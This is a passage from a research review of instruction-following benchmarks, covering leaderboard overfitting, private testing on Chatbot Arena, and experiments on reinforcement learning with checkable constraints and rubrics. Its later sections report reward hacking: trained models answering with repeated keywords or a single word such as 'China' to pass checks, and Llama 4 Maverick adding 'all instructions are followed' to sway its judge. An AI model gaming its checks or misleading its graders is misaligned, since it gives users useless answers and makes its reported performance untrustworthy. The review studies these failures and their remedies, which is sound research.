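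Outside such attacks, there is less overfitting than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real competition on predicting photo quality, and the rankings hardly changed because the teams had overfitted very little. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who respond only to clear improvements are effectively using the Ladder already. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites an analysis of many competitions that also found little substantial overfitting. Models scored 3% to 15% lower on new versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two heavily used image tests, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the new and old images.

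These results are only partly reassuring for instruction following, because they come from much larger tests. The photo competition's public leaderboard used 3,600 items, 12 times as many as the 300-prompt test, which makes chance differences about 3.5 times smaller.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is open to these problems even though it collects new votes all the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* documents developers testing many private versions of a model there and publishing only the one they preferred. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They collected comparisons from January to March 2025 and identified anonymous models by asking each one who had made it, which is not always reliable. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google.

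To measure the effect of luck, the researchers entered one of Cohere's models, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different labels. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena, as the site is now called, replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but noise alone is enough for a developer to benefit from picking the best score. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each score. On average, the better of two identical entries would therefore score about 6 points too high, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high.

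Estimates of the gain in practice vary widely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports its own simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. It put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* reports Messing's estimate of 56 points for 27 versions, which a better evaluation design could reduce to 32. By the site's formula, an 11-point lead corresponds to winning 51.6% of comparisons and a 56-point lead to winning 58%.

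The disagreement is partly about whether to count only the advantage from luck. Arena's figure is plausible for that advantage, and new votes remove it. But if the versions really differ, the developer also gains by finding the one that voters like best, and new votes don't remove that gain. The two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that the researchers entered scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between, though some of that gap may also be luck. Arena thinks it is good that developers can identify their best models, but this is good for users only to the extent that they want what the site's voters want.

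### Unequal access to data

Developers also learn from the requests that visitors send to their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. One reason is that the site showed some developers' models far more often than others'. These requests help developers prepare for later votes, since 7.3% of the prompts in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

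The researchers trained three versions of a model with 7 billion parameters, changing only the share of training data that came from Chatbot Arena. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge and Llama 3.1 8B as the opponent:

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
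| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. The MMLU score is weak evidence for this, because MMLU tests knowledge, which we wouldn't expect practice with chat requests to improve. A test on requests from a different group of users would show more clearly whether the model had improved at following instructions or only at Arena. Arena also pointed out that ArenaHard uses a model judge, so the experiment does not show how much the model would gain in human votes.

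### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. An experimental version ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the model they could download. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, in which the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

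Neowin reported that the ordinary version of Meta's model later ranked below rivals that were months old. A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its results. Whatever Meta intended, more votes on the experimental version could not have fixed the problem, because they would only have measured more precisely how much people liked a model Meta had not released.

The operators have since changed some of their rules. In September 2025, they began marking the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model had collected enough new votes (LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2025). Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score listed before the model is generally available to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes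 the model until it can retest it.

The new votes deal with luck, and the written confirmation deals with cases like Llama 4. But developers can still test several versions privately and receive conversation data from those tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended publishing the scores of all tested versions and strictly limiting their number, for example to three at a time, but Arena's policy does neither.

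### What a benchmark report should state

Miller recommends giving the number of questions and the standard error with every score, plus the number of groups if some questions are related. For a comparison between two models, the report should also give the paired difference, its confidence interval and the correlation between the models' results. Readers need some further information to judge whether a difference is real:

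- how many versions the developer tested, and whether the reported score comes from the same prompts used to choose between them
- how often the developer looked at the test's results during development
- whether the tested model is exactly the one that users get
- how many times each prompt was run, with which settings and, if there was one, which judge.

Suppose a new model scores 83% on the 300-prompt test and its rival scores 80%. If the correlation between their per-prompt results is 0.5, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.4 to 7.4 points, even before any correction for shared constraint types. If the 83% was the best score among ten versions tested on the same prompts, luck in choosing the version could explain most or all of the lead.

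## Experiments on whether training carries over to unseen instructions

A model can reliably do well on new prompts even if it follows only the kinds of constraint it was trained on. To test whether it can also follow other kinds, researchers change its training and compare the effect on familiar and unfamiliar constraints.

### Leaving a dataset out of Tülu 3

In 2024, Lambert and colleagues ran an early and clear experiment on whether training carries over to unseen instructions, using tests they had saved until Tülu 3 was finished. For checkable constraints, they used IFEval during development and saved IFEval-OOD for the end. They designed the saved tests separately from the development tests and tried to make the prompts resemble ordinary use, for instance by not presenting worked examples as earlier turns of a conversation.

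They also ran the saved tests on versions of their 8-billion-parameter model that had skipped part of the training data. These scores come from the imitation stage:

| Training data | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72.8% | 17.6% |
| Without the data written for imaginary users | 53.6% | 18.0% |
| Without the safety data | 71.0% | 17.6% |
| Without the maths data | 70.6% | 18.3% |

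The data for imaginary users included the 29,980 instructions based on IFEval's 25 constraint types. With this data, the model scored 19.2 points higher on IFEval and 0.4 points lower on IFEval-OOD. Training on the 25 types therefore seems to have done little to help it follow other constraints.

Comparing two versions of one model gives better evidence of overfitting than the raw gap between IFEval and IFEval-OOD scores. The finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.4% on IFEval and 24.3% on IFEval-OOD, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.0% and 34.5%. Lambert and colleagues conclude from such gaps that models generally overfit to IFEval. But IFEval-OOD is also harder. Avoiding commas is easier than starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, so there would be a gap even if nobody had trained on IFEval. When two versions of one model are scored on the same two tests, this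 difference in difficulty is the same for both. If the extra data had taught the model to follow constraints in general, its IFEval-OOD score should have risen too.

The next stage of training, on pairs of better and worse answers, raised the IFEval-OOD score from 17.6% to 23.9%, so the benchmark was not too hard for a model this small to show improvement. The IFEval score rose by 8.3 points in the same stage, which suggests that some of what the model learned carried over to unseen instructions.

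A more serious weakness is that the researchers removed other material along with the instructions. The data for imaginary users made up about 285,000 of the 939,000 training prompts, and most of it was maths and Python problems. Leaving out the maths data instead lowered the IFEval score by only 2.2 points, so removing the instructions probably caused most of the fall.

Tülu 3 had learned to write its maths in LaTeX, a typesetting language that the development test often required. It also used LaTeX on the held-out maths test, where this interfered with its reasoning and stopped the scoring program from finding its answers.

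In open-ended chat, Tülu 3 8B beat Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval, the development test, by 34.5% to 24.2%, but lost on HREF, the held-out test, by 32.7% to 38.5%. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the two tests contain different kinds of requests. Llama may also have benefited because HREF's judge and baseline are both Llama models.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues, the team behind IFBench, tested whether a different kind of training would carry over better to unseen instructions. They took requests from Tülu 3's training data and added constraints drawn from IFEval's 25 types and from 29 training types of their own, which they call IFTrain. They kept a list of conflicting constraints to avoid impossible combinations. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts.

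For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers, and a program checks whether each one meets the constraints. The training method, GRPO, then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Training took about a day on eight processors.

None of the prompts used IFBench's 58 types, apart from the small overlap between the training and test lists. IFBench scores still rose a great deal:

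| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1% | 92.2% | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7% | 89.1% | 31.3% | 45.9% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7% | 74.5% | 16.7% | 44.6% |

The paper's figures are inconsistent. In the introduction, Tülu 3 8B rises from 82.4% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 28.9% to 45.9% on IFBench. Those starting scores are for the finished Tülu 3 model, but the experiment began from the version before its last stage of training. The 45.9% matches the result for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, so it may be a copying error. One table also lists the starting IFBench score as 25.2%. The gain on IFBench was about 19 points according to the tables and 17 according to the introduction.

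Tülu 3 8B improved most on IFBench's word constraints, where its score rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Its score rose from 35.2% to 64.3% on format constraints and from 13.3% to 36.7% on sentence constraints, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on counting constraints.

These results show that a model can improve on constraint types it was not trained on, though the new types shared some skills with the training types. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote IFTrain to teach skills that models lacked, such as copying, counting and formatting, and IFBench has categories for all three. For example, learning to copy part of the prompt prepares a model well for copying the prompt with a change.

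Reinforcement learning also seems to have helped more with familiar constraints than with new ones. In one comparison, the researchers trained copies of Tülu 3 on the same prompts, using either GRPO or pairs of answers in which one met every constraint and the other missed at least one. The GRPO models scored 9 to 10 points higher on IFEval but only 1 to 3 points higher on IFBench. The better of the two GRPO models reached 89.7% on IFEval and 30.6% on IFBench. The main experiment's model scored only slightly higher on IFEval, at 92.2%, but 14 points higher on IFBench, so an IFEval score is a poor guide to how far training has carried over.

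### Which training choices helped

Pyatkin and colleagues first varied the maximum number of constraints in a training prompt, from one to six. Models trained with more constraints per prompt generally did better on both IFEval and IFBench. The best maximum was five or six, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two.

They then trained on all 29 IFTrain types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's types. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, as expected, while IFBench scores changed less. The researchers conclude that training on a larger and more varied set of types helps a model generalise. The evidence for this is weaker for unseen types than for familiar ones, because the effect on IFBench was small. That may be because the 29 IFTrain types already covered most of what IFEval's types could add.

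Another experiment kept the instruction types the same but changed the numbers. For a limit on the number of sentences, for example, the test used values from 1 to 20 and the training data used values from 20 to 40. Models trained on numbers outside the test's range did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test's range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's did as well as those trained on the test's range alone, and often better. Learning to write at most 30 sentences therefore does not fully teach a model to write at most five, which suggests that holding out a range of numbers makes a test somewhat harder to prepare for.

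The researchers also left whole categories of IFEval constraint out of training. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most, while removing upper- and lower-case constraints or format constraints barely changed it. Tülu 3 already met 94.2% of format constraints before this training, compared with 68.6% of length constraints, so it had little room to improve on format. This may explain why removing format constraints made little difference, though practice on other categories may also have taught the model about format. Separate scores for each omitted category would be more informative than the overall IFEval score.

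The last change was to train on conversations in which the constraint arrives after a first answer. The paper's table does not support its claim that this training mostly improved IFBench scores in the same setting. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 68.6% after training on conversations and 71.7% after training on single requests, and the base version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 50.0% either way. On IFEval's constraints, which were in the training data, the Instruct model improved from 85.2% to 90.2%. Training on conversations thus helped only with constraints seen in training. The Instruct model did best on IFBench after training on a mixture of single requests and conversations, scoring 54.8% on single requests and 72.9% on conversations.

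### Small changes to familiar prompts

A model may also fail when a familiar request changes only slightly. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 48 IFEval prompts about word counts, varied the count from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, and tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the resulting 10,944 prompts. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make the model fail many prompts it had passed.

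They then built a larger test, IFEval++, by having a language model write nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts:

- Three reword the prompt without changing what it asks for.
- Three add another constraint that is compatible with the original ones. The program ignores the addition and checks only the original constraints.
- Three change a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". If the constraint has no detail to change, they put it in a different task.

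Another model used the scoring functions' code to check the variants for mistakes. In a trial with 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, it caught all but three.

The main measure, reliable@10, is the share of the 541 groups in which a model passes the original prompt and all nine variants. GPT-5 did best among the 46 models. It passed 95.9% of the original prompts but only 78.4% of the complete groups, a relative drop of 18.3%. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative drop, 61.8%, going from 58.0% to 22.2%. The ranking of models also changed. Google's Gemma 3 27B was 17th of 26 open models on IFEval and 7th on IFEval++.

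These scores would drop even if the variants were no harder than the originals, because a model must pass ten prompts instead of one. If GPT-5 passed each prompt independently 95.9% of the time, it would pass all ten in only 66% of groups. Its actual score was higher because its failures clustered in certain groups. The drop alone is therefore not evidence that GPT-5 overfitted to IFEval's wording. A lower average score on the variants than on the originals would be better evidence.

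Rewording caused the fewest failures. GPT-5 passed the original and all three reworded prompts in 90.4% of groups, compared with 88.7% for changed details and 86.5% for added constraints. Dong and colleagues suggest that extra constraints make an answer harder to plan, even when they do not conflict with the original ones. If so, the lower score on added constraints shows a weakness but not necessarily memorisation.

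Researchers also trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on two kinds of data to try to improve its reliable@10 score on IFEval++. General instructions slightly lowered the score, while new variants of IFEval's own prompts raised it above 45%. The researchers had removed only exact matches with IFEval++ from these variants, so the model still trained on prompts very similar to the test items, which shows that a high IFEval++ score can also come from narrow training.

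IFEval++ uses the same 25 constraint types as IFEval, covers only English, and does not check how well an answer does the task. It can show whether a model handles these constraints consistently, but not whether it can follow others.

### Training on the test task

Developers can raise a model's score without training on any test item, by training it on the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Examples include adding question-and-answer templates to pretraining data, or choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores. They do not regard it as cheating, since developers want models to be good at tasks, and some training of this kind is reasonable and probably unavoidable. However, a comparison between two models may reflect how much each was trained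 on the test task.

They studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention such practices. To compare models that had used different amounts of computing power, they fitted the formula

*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

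Here *A* is the model's accuracy, *C* is its pretraining compute, *c* is the point at which accuracy begins to rise above guessing, and *r* is the accuracy of guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The correction is to give every model the same additional training before testing it. This training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap between them on each benchmark shrank to about half a point, which was not statistically significant.

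To check the method, the researchers took only older models and trained some of them on these tasks. This produced gaps of 8.6 and 22.3 points between the trained models and the rest, similar to the gaps between older and newer models. When they then trained both groups on the same task data, the gaps fell to 0.6 points.

A further experiment makes leaked answers an unlikely explanation for the newer models' lead on MMLU. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when the researchers measured which answer each model assigned the highest probability. When the researchers presented the same questions as a list of lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models did better. Models that had memorised the answers should have led in both formats, so the newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice questions in general.

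Results from Pyatkin and colleagues allow a rough version of this correction for instruction following. Before training on checkable constraints, their three post-trained models scored between 16.7% and 31.3% on IFBench. After similar training, all three scored between 44.6% and 45.9%. Much of the original difference may therefore have come from how much each model had already been trained on such constraints. Three models are too few to be sure, and their IFEval scores did not converge in the same way. OLMo 2 was 19.4 points behind Tülu 3 on IFEval before the training and 17.7 points behind afterwards.

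The correction is most useful to someone choosing a model to train further. Someone who uses the model as released gets a real advantage if its developer already trained it to do what they want, such as keeping to a word limit. The correction also requires access to the model's weights or some other way to train it, so outsiders often cannot apply it to closed models.

### Repeat experiments in 2026

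Two teams have since repeated the IFBench training experiment and added tests scored against rubrics. Both found the same large improvement on IFBench but little or none on the added tests.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained Tülu 3 8B and two small Qwen3 models on 95,373 prompts released by the IFBench team, each with one to five constraints. They trained each Qwen3 model both with and without written-out reasoning. The average IFBench score across the five settings rose from 27.0% to 44.9%.

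They then compared each trained model with its starting version on AdvancedIF and two older rubric tests, FollowBench and ComplexBench. The trained model scored higher in only 14 of the 45 comparisons (nine measures in five settings). Without reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model got worse on all nine measures, and its pass rate on AdvancedIF's single requests fell from 18.1% to 12.4%. With reasoning, it did better. Its largest improvement on ComplexBench was in format, the measure closest to the training constraints, which rose from 51.5% to 55.1%.

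Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on either IFTrain or LIFT-Train, a training set they made with the same software as their LIFT benchmark:

| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

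Each training set greatly improved the score on its related benchmark and had little effect on most of the others. The changes on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are small enough to be due to chance. But if instruction following were one general skill, a model that gained 40 points on LIFT should have gained more than one point on IFBench.

The drops in rubric test scores do not necessarily mean that these models became worse at following unfamiliar constraints. Training on checkable constraints alone also made their answers shorter or less useful, which would lower their scores on a rubric that requires particular content. The experiments do not separate the two effects.

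Training can carry over well when the constraints are familiar and only their arrangement changes. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B only on documents whose constraints applied to single sections. Its average score on tasks where constraints applied to the whole text rose from 0.60 to 0.81. Training on both arrangements raised it to 0.90.

Training on a broader range of instructions gives smaller but more even improvements. In *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model writes increasingly difficult instructions and another copy learns to follow them. The instructions include constraints that a program cannot check, so the model also judges its own answers. After three rounds, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct had improved by 2.9 to 6.6 points on all six tests, which included IFEval, the Chinese rubric test CFBench, a writing test and a test of multi-step tasks with tools. When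 the difficulty of the instructions stayed fixed, the model gained 1 to 2 points on the three tests the researchers compared, against about 4 to 5 with the full method. The researchers did not test the model on IFBench, so the results cannot be compared directly with those of the other two experiments.

All these models are small or at least a generation behind the leading ones. A stronger model may learn something more general from the same training. Comparable experiments on closed models would need their developers' help.

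### General skill or practice on IFBench?

IFBench's constraint types and the code that checks them were public while scores on the benchmark rose, so developers may have trained their models on those types, on similar ones, or on following instructions in general.

The boundary between these is blurred because developers can easily produce more constraints. *Rufus-Air* (2026) starts with a hand-written pool of single constraints. A language model expands the pool into 14,000 prompts with two to six constraints each and writes a program to check each constraint. Whether an improvement on IFBench from such data counts as general skill depends largely on how much the original pool resembles IFBench.

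A good way to find out would be to repeat the Tülu 3 comparison with new constraint types that researchers write and keep private. They would choose a set on which models released before IFBench score about the same as they do on IFBench. Those models cannot have trained on the published types, so similar scores would suggest that the new set is about as hard as IFBench.

Suppose an older model scores 45% on both IFBench and the new set, and a recent one scores 83% on IFBench. If the recent model also scores about 83% on the new set, its improvement is general, at least for constraints of this kind. If it scores 55%, only about 10 of its 38 points carried over, and the rest probably came from practice on the published types or similar ones. A new set the size of IFBench could reveal a difference this large, but probably not a five-point difference.

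The new constraint types should also come from people who did not write the existing ones. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes IFEval, IFTrain and IFBench as extensions of a common family of constraints. Another extension by the same designers might again focus on counting words and rearranging letters, and a model could do well on it without improving on the content and tone constraints that users often write. Researchers could check for this by testing the same models against rubrics drawn from users' own requests.

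A developer could get a more direct answer by training two versions of a model, one with constraint practice and one without, and testing both on IFBench and the new set. If the practice improved only the IFBench score, it only prepared the model for that test. The developer should also compare how useful the two versions' answers are, since the small-model experiments suggest that this practice can make answers less useful.

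## Experiments in which the score rises and the answer gets worse

Pyatkin and colleagues, who created IFBench, trained their own model, Tülu 3 8B, on checkable constraints. It got much better at following them, including kinds it had not been trained on. But its win rate fell from 33.5% to 21.3% on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares answers to ordinary requests. Its scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 2.3 points, so it had not become less capable in general. This is an example of over-optimisation, in which training raises the score used as a reward but makes the model worse at what the developer wanted.

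The Qwen2.5 7B model that scored 53.7% on IFBench won only 1.1% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval. It had gone straight from pretraining to constraint training. The researchers attribute its low scores on other tests to the lack of any other post-training, so the constraint training may not have caused them. Still, a model can evidently do well on IFBench and be a very poor assistant.

Three things can cause a score to rise while answers get worse, and each needs a different remedy. The test may not measure quality, so a useless answer passes. A judge meant to assess quality may misjudge it, for instance by favouring long answers. Or the request may contain a constraint that nobody could meet without making the answer worse, in which case the worse answer may be what the user asked for.

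### A maths answer made of keywords

Pyatkin and colleagues give an example of an over-optimised answer. The prompt describes a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and would sell 25 more for every yuan it took off the price. It asks which price cut gives the highest daily profit. A few lines of algebra give the answer, a cut of 19.60 yuan for a profit of 10,404 yuan. The prompt also requires at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, at least five uses of "interview", and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model's reward had not depended on the mathematics, and it ignored the question and repeated those five words in bold, over and over.

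GPT-4.1 also rated how well answers from before and after the training did the underlying task, with the constraints hidden. The earlier answers got higher ratings on both IFEval and IFBench prompts.

Part of this gap comes from the method. Three of IFBench's 58 constraint types require the model to copy some text, and two of these explicitly forbid it from answering the request. A judge that isn't shown such a constraint will give a low rating to a response that follows it perfectly.

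### Adding a quality score to the reward

Pyatkin and colleagues' remedy was to add a second signal from a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. If *V* is the reward for meeting constraints and *S* is the reward model's score, the final reward *F* is

- *V* + 1 if *V* > 0 and *S* > 7
- *V* − 0.5 if *V* > 0 and *S* ≤ 7
- *V* if *V* ≤ 0.

The threshold was set at 7 because that was about the average score. An answer that meets no constraint gets no credit for quality, so the model still has to follow instructions to earn anything. Among answers that meet at least one constraint, those above the threshold get 1.5 points more than those below it. If each constraint is worth one point, a good answer that meets one constraint earns 2 points. A list of keywords earns 1.5 points if it meets two constraints and 2.5 if it meets three, which is more than the good answer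 earns.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| Reward for constraints only | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Combined reward | 86.1% | 30.0% | 31.6% |

The combined reward recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval. The researchers describe its instruction-following scores as slightly lower, but it kept less than half of the improvement on IFEval and about a quarter on IFBench. Shorter training may explain some of the difference, since the combined run lasted 1,100 steps and their runs typically lasted 2,000.

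### The same pattern in newer models

Yoon and colleagues looked for this problem in the frontier models of 2026. They averaged quality ratings from three model judges and found that models with higher IFBench scores tended to give worse answers to the underlying requests. All the models they compared did well on the same requests without constraints. Adding the constraints lowered quality most in the models that were best at meeting them.

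In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave an explanation that scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its entire answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but scored 2.00. These results make it more plausible that some models with low IFBench scores, perhaps including Claude, miss constraints partly because they prioritize the task.

A comparison between different models cannot show that constraint training caused the loss. Yoon and colleagues' own training runs are better evidence because they compare each model before and after training. Across five settings, training on constraints alone lowered the average quality rating from 4.51 to 2.96. The copying constraints can explain only part of this drop. If all 58 constraint types appear equally often, about 5% of prompts involve copying, and even a fall from 10 to 1 on all of them would lower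 the average by less than half a point.

When Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on IFTrain, the model was earning the maximum reward by step 180. By then, the median length of its answers to held-out prompts had fallen from 114 words to 28.5, and by step 390 it was 18. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times, the model answered "China" and received full marks.

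### When the constraint conflicts with the task

"China" is a bad answer, and a good one was possible, since a writer could produce at least a short chapter without using any word five times. Other constraints make a loss of quality unavoidable. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, and the best summary that obeys this rule will almost certainly be worse than the best one without it. The hand checks on IFBench's prompts were meant to catch outright contradictions, not milder conflicts like this one.

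A low quality rating on such a prompt may therefore be due to the request rather than a fault in the model. Yoon and colleagues' results help separate these two causes. On prompts where a model met the constraints both before and after training, its quality rating still fell by an average of 1.26 points. The constraints could not have forced this drop, because the model had met them with a better answer before training. On prompts where the model failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points, and some of that loss may have been unavoidable.

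To tell whether the model or the request is at fault in a particular case, a person could write the best answer they can within the constraint and compare it with the model's. If even the person's answer is poor, the request is at fault. A helpful model might then say that the constraint will spoil the result, but neither IFBench's program nor a judge that sees only the bare request would score it higher for saying so.

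### Ways to detect and prevent the problem

*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tests for empty answers with trap instructions that invite a shortcut. One asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets, where a model taking the shortcut would just write the word "title" in the brackets. A program checks the answers for known shortcuts, including copied placeholders, dummy lists and pointless repetition. The researchers kept these instructions out of the reward because a model trained on them could learn to avoid the listed patterns without giving better answers. The program detects only the shortcuts on its list, so a low detection rate does not rule out others.

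To prevent this behaviour, Guo and colleagues had a model judge whether each answer fulfilled the intention behind the request. An answer earned a reward only if it passed both this check and the ordinary ones, so an empty answer earned nothing. Under Pyatkin and colleagues' formula, an empty answer could still earn half a point or more. Adding the check reduced the share of trap instructions that produced a shortcut from 14.53% to 7.60%.

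Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, does without a judge. It relies on the idea that a good answer to a request with constraints should also be a plausible answer to the request alone. For a request *x*, constraints *c* and answer *y*, Bayes' rule gives

log P(*y* | *x*, *c*) = log P(*c* | *y*, *x*) + log P(*y* | *x*) − log P(*c* | *x*)

The last term is the same for every answer. The first term on the right depends on whether the answer meets the constraints, which a program can check. The middle term is the probability of the answer given the request alone, and the ordinary reward leaves it out. A model asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times met the constraint by answering "config", which is a very improbable answer to a request for an explanation.

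Rewarding probability directly also fails, because repetitive text is highly predictable. CALIF therefore sets a range for each prompt. Before training, the model answers the prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The researchers calculate each answer's average log-probability per token, given the prompt without the constraints, and use the two values as the lower and upper limits. During training, an answer below the range receives only its reward for constraints. An answer within the range receives a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint, and an answer above the range receives no reward.

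The results for Qwen3-1.7B show why the upper limit matters:

| Reward | IFBench | Quality (1–10) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Constraints plus direct reward for probability | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

CALIF preserved quality but lost about two-thirds of the gain on IFBench. Increasing the penalty for moving away from the original model was a worse compromise. When Yoon and colleagues raised this penalty until quality fully recovered, the IFBench score rose by less than one point.

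The quality ratings may penalise short answers too heavily because the judge's instructions mention depth. But CALIF also improved 40 of 45 results on three rubric tests, while the reward based on constraints alone improved only 14, so CALIF probably did more than restore length.

Developers can also reward the model for doing the task, as Goldstein and colleagues did with LIFT-Train, where most of the reward depends on what the document contains. Qwen2.5 7B's median answer stayed between 389 and 534 words throughout this training. A version without outlines, which is more like IFTrain, did not produce the collapse either, but its topics still differed from IFTrain's, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the content criteria. This kind of reward also needs a judge to decide whether the content is there.

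### Rubrics as rewards

He et al., who created AdvancedIF, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with a reward for meeting every criterion in a rubric. Early in their experiments, the model began adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and these sometimes led the judge to mark the criteria as met.

He et al. trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its F1 score from 0.515 to 0.728. They also added two criteria to every rubric, one against odd additions such as long self-evaluations and one against answers that break off early. With these changes, the model's AdvancedIF score rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. They say the two criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with examples and do not report how often the behaviour occurred.

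A better judge helps only if the rubric covers what matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated judge errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models from different companies then checked the results.

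Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three stronger models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or one that merely mentioned the right topic.

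The rubrics caused problems even with the better judge. When the three stronger models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

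A likely explanation is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights, and their reference judges are also language models. But the same three models gave opposite verdicts with and without the rubric, so a weak judge cannot be the whole cause.

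The researchers also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting other models. They had the model write answers with the rubric visible, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was hidden. This gap shrinks as the model learns to produce such answers without seeing the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the scores given by the stronger models peaked, even though the training reward kept rising.

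Other researchers change the rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that the model never has a fixed rubric to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) presents a method for repairing faulty rubrics before training. The two methods could be useful together, because randomly leaving out criteria cannot add missing ones.

### Longer answers and model judges

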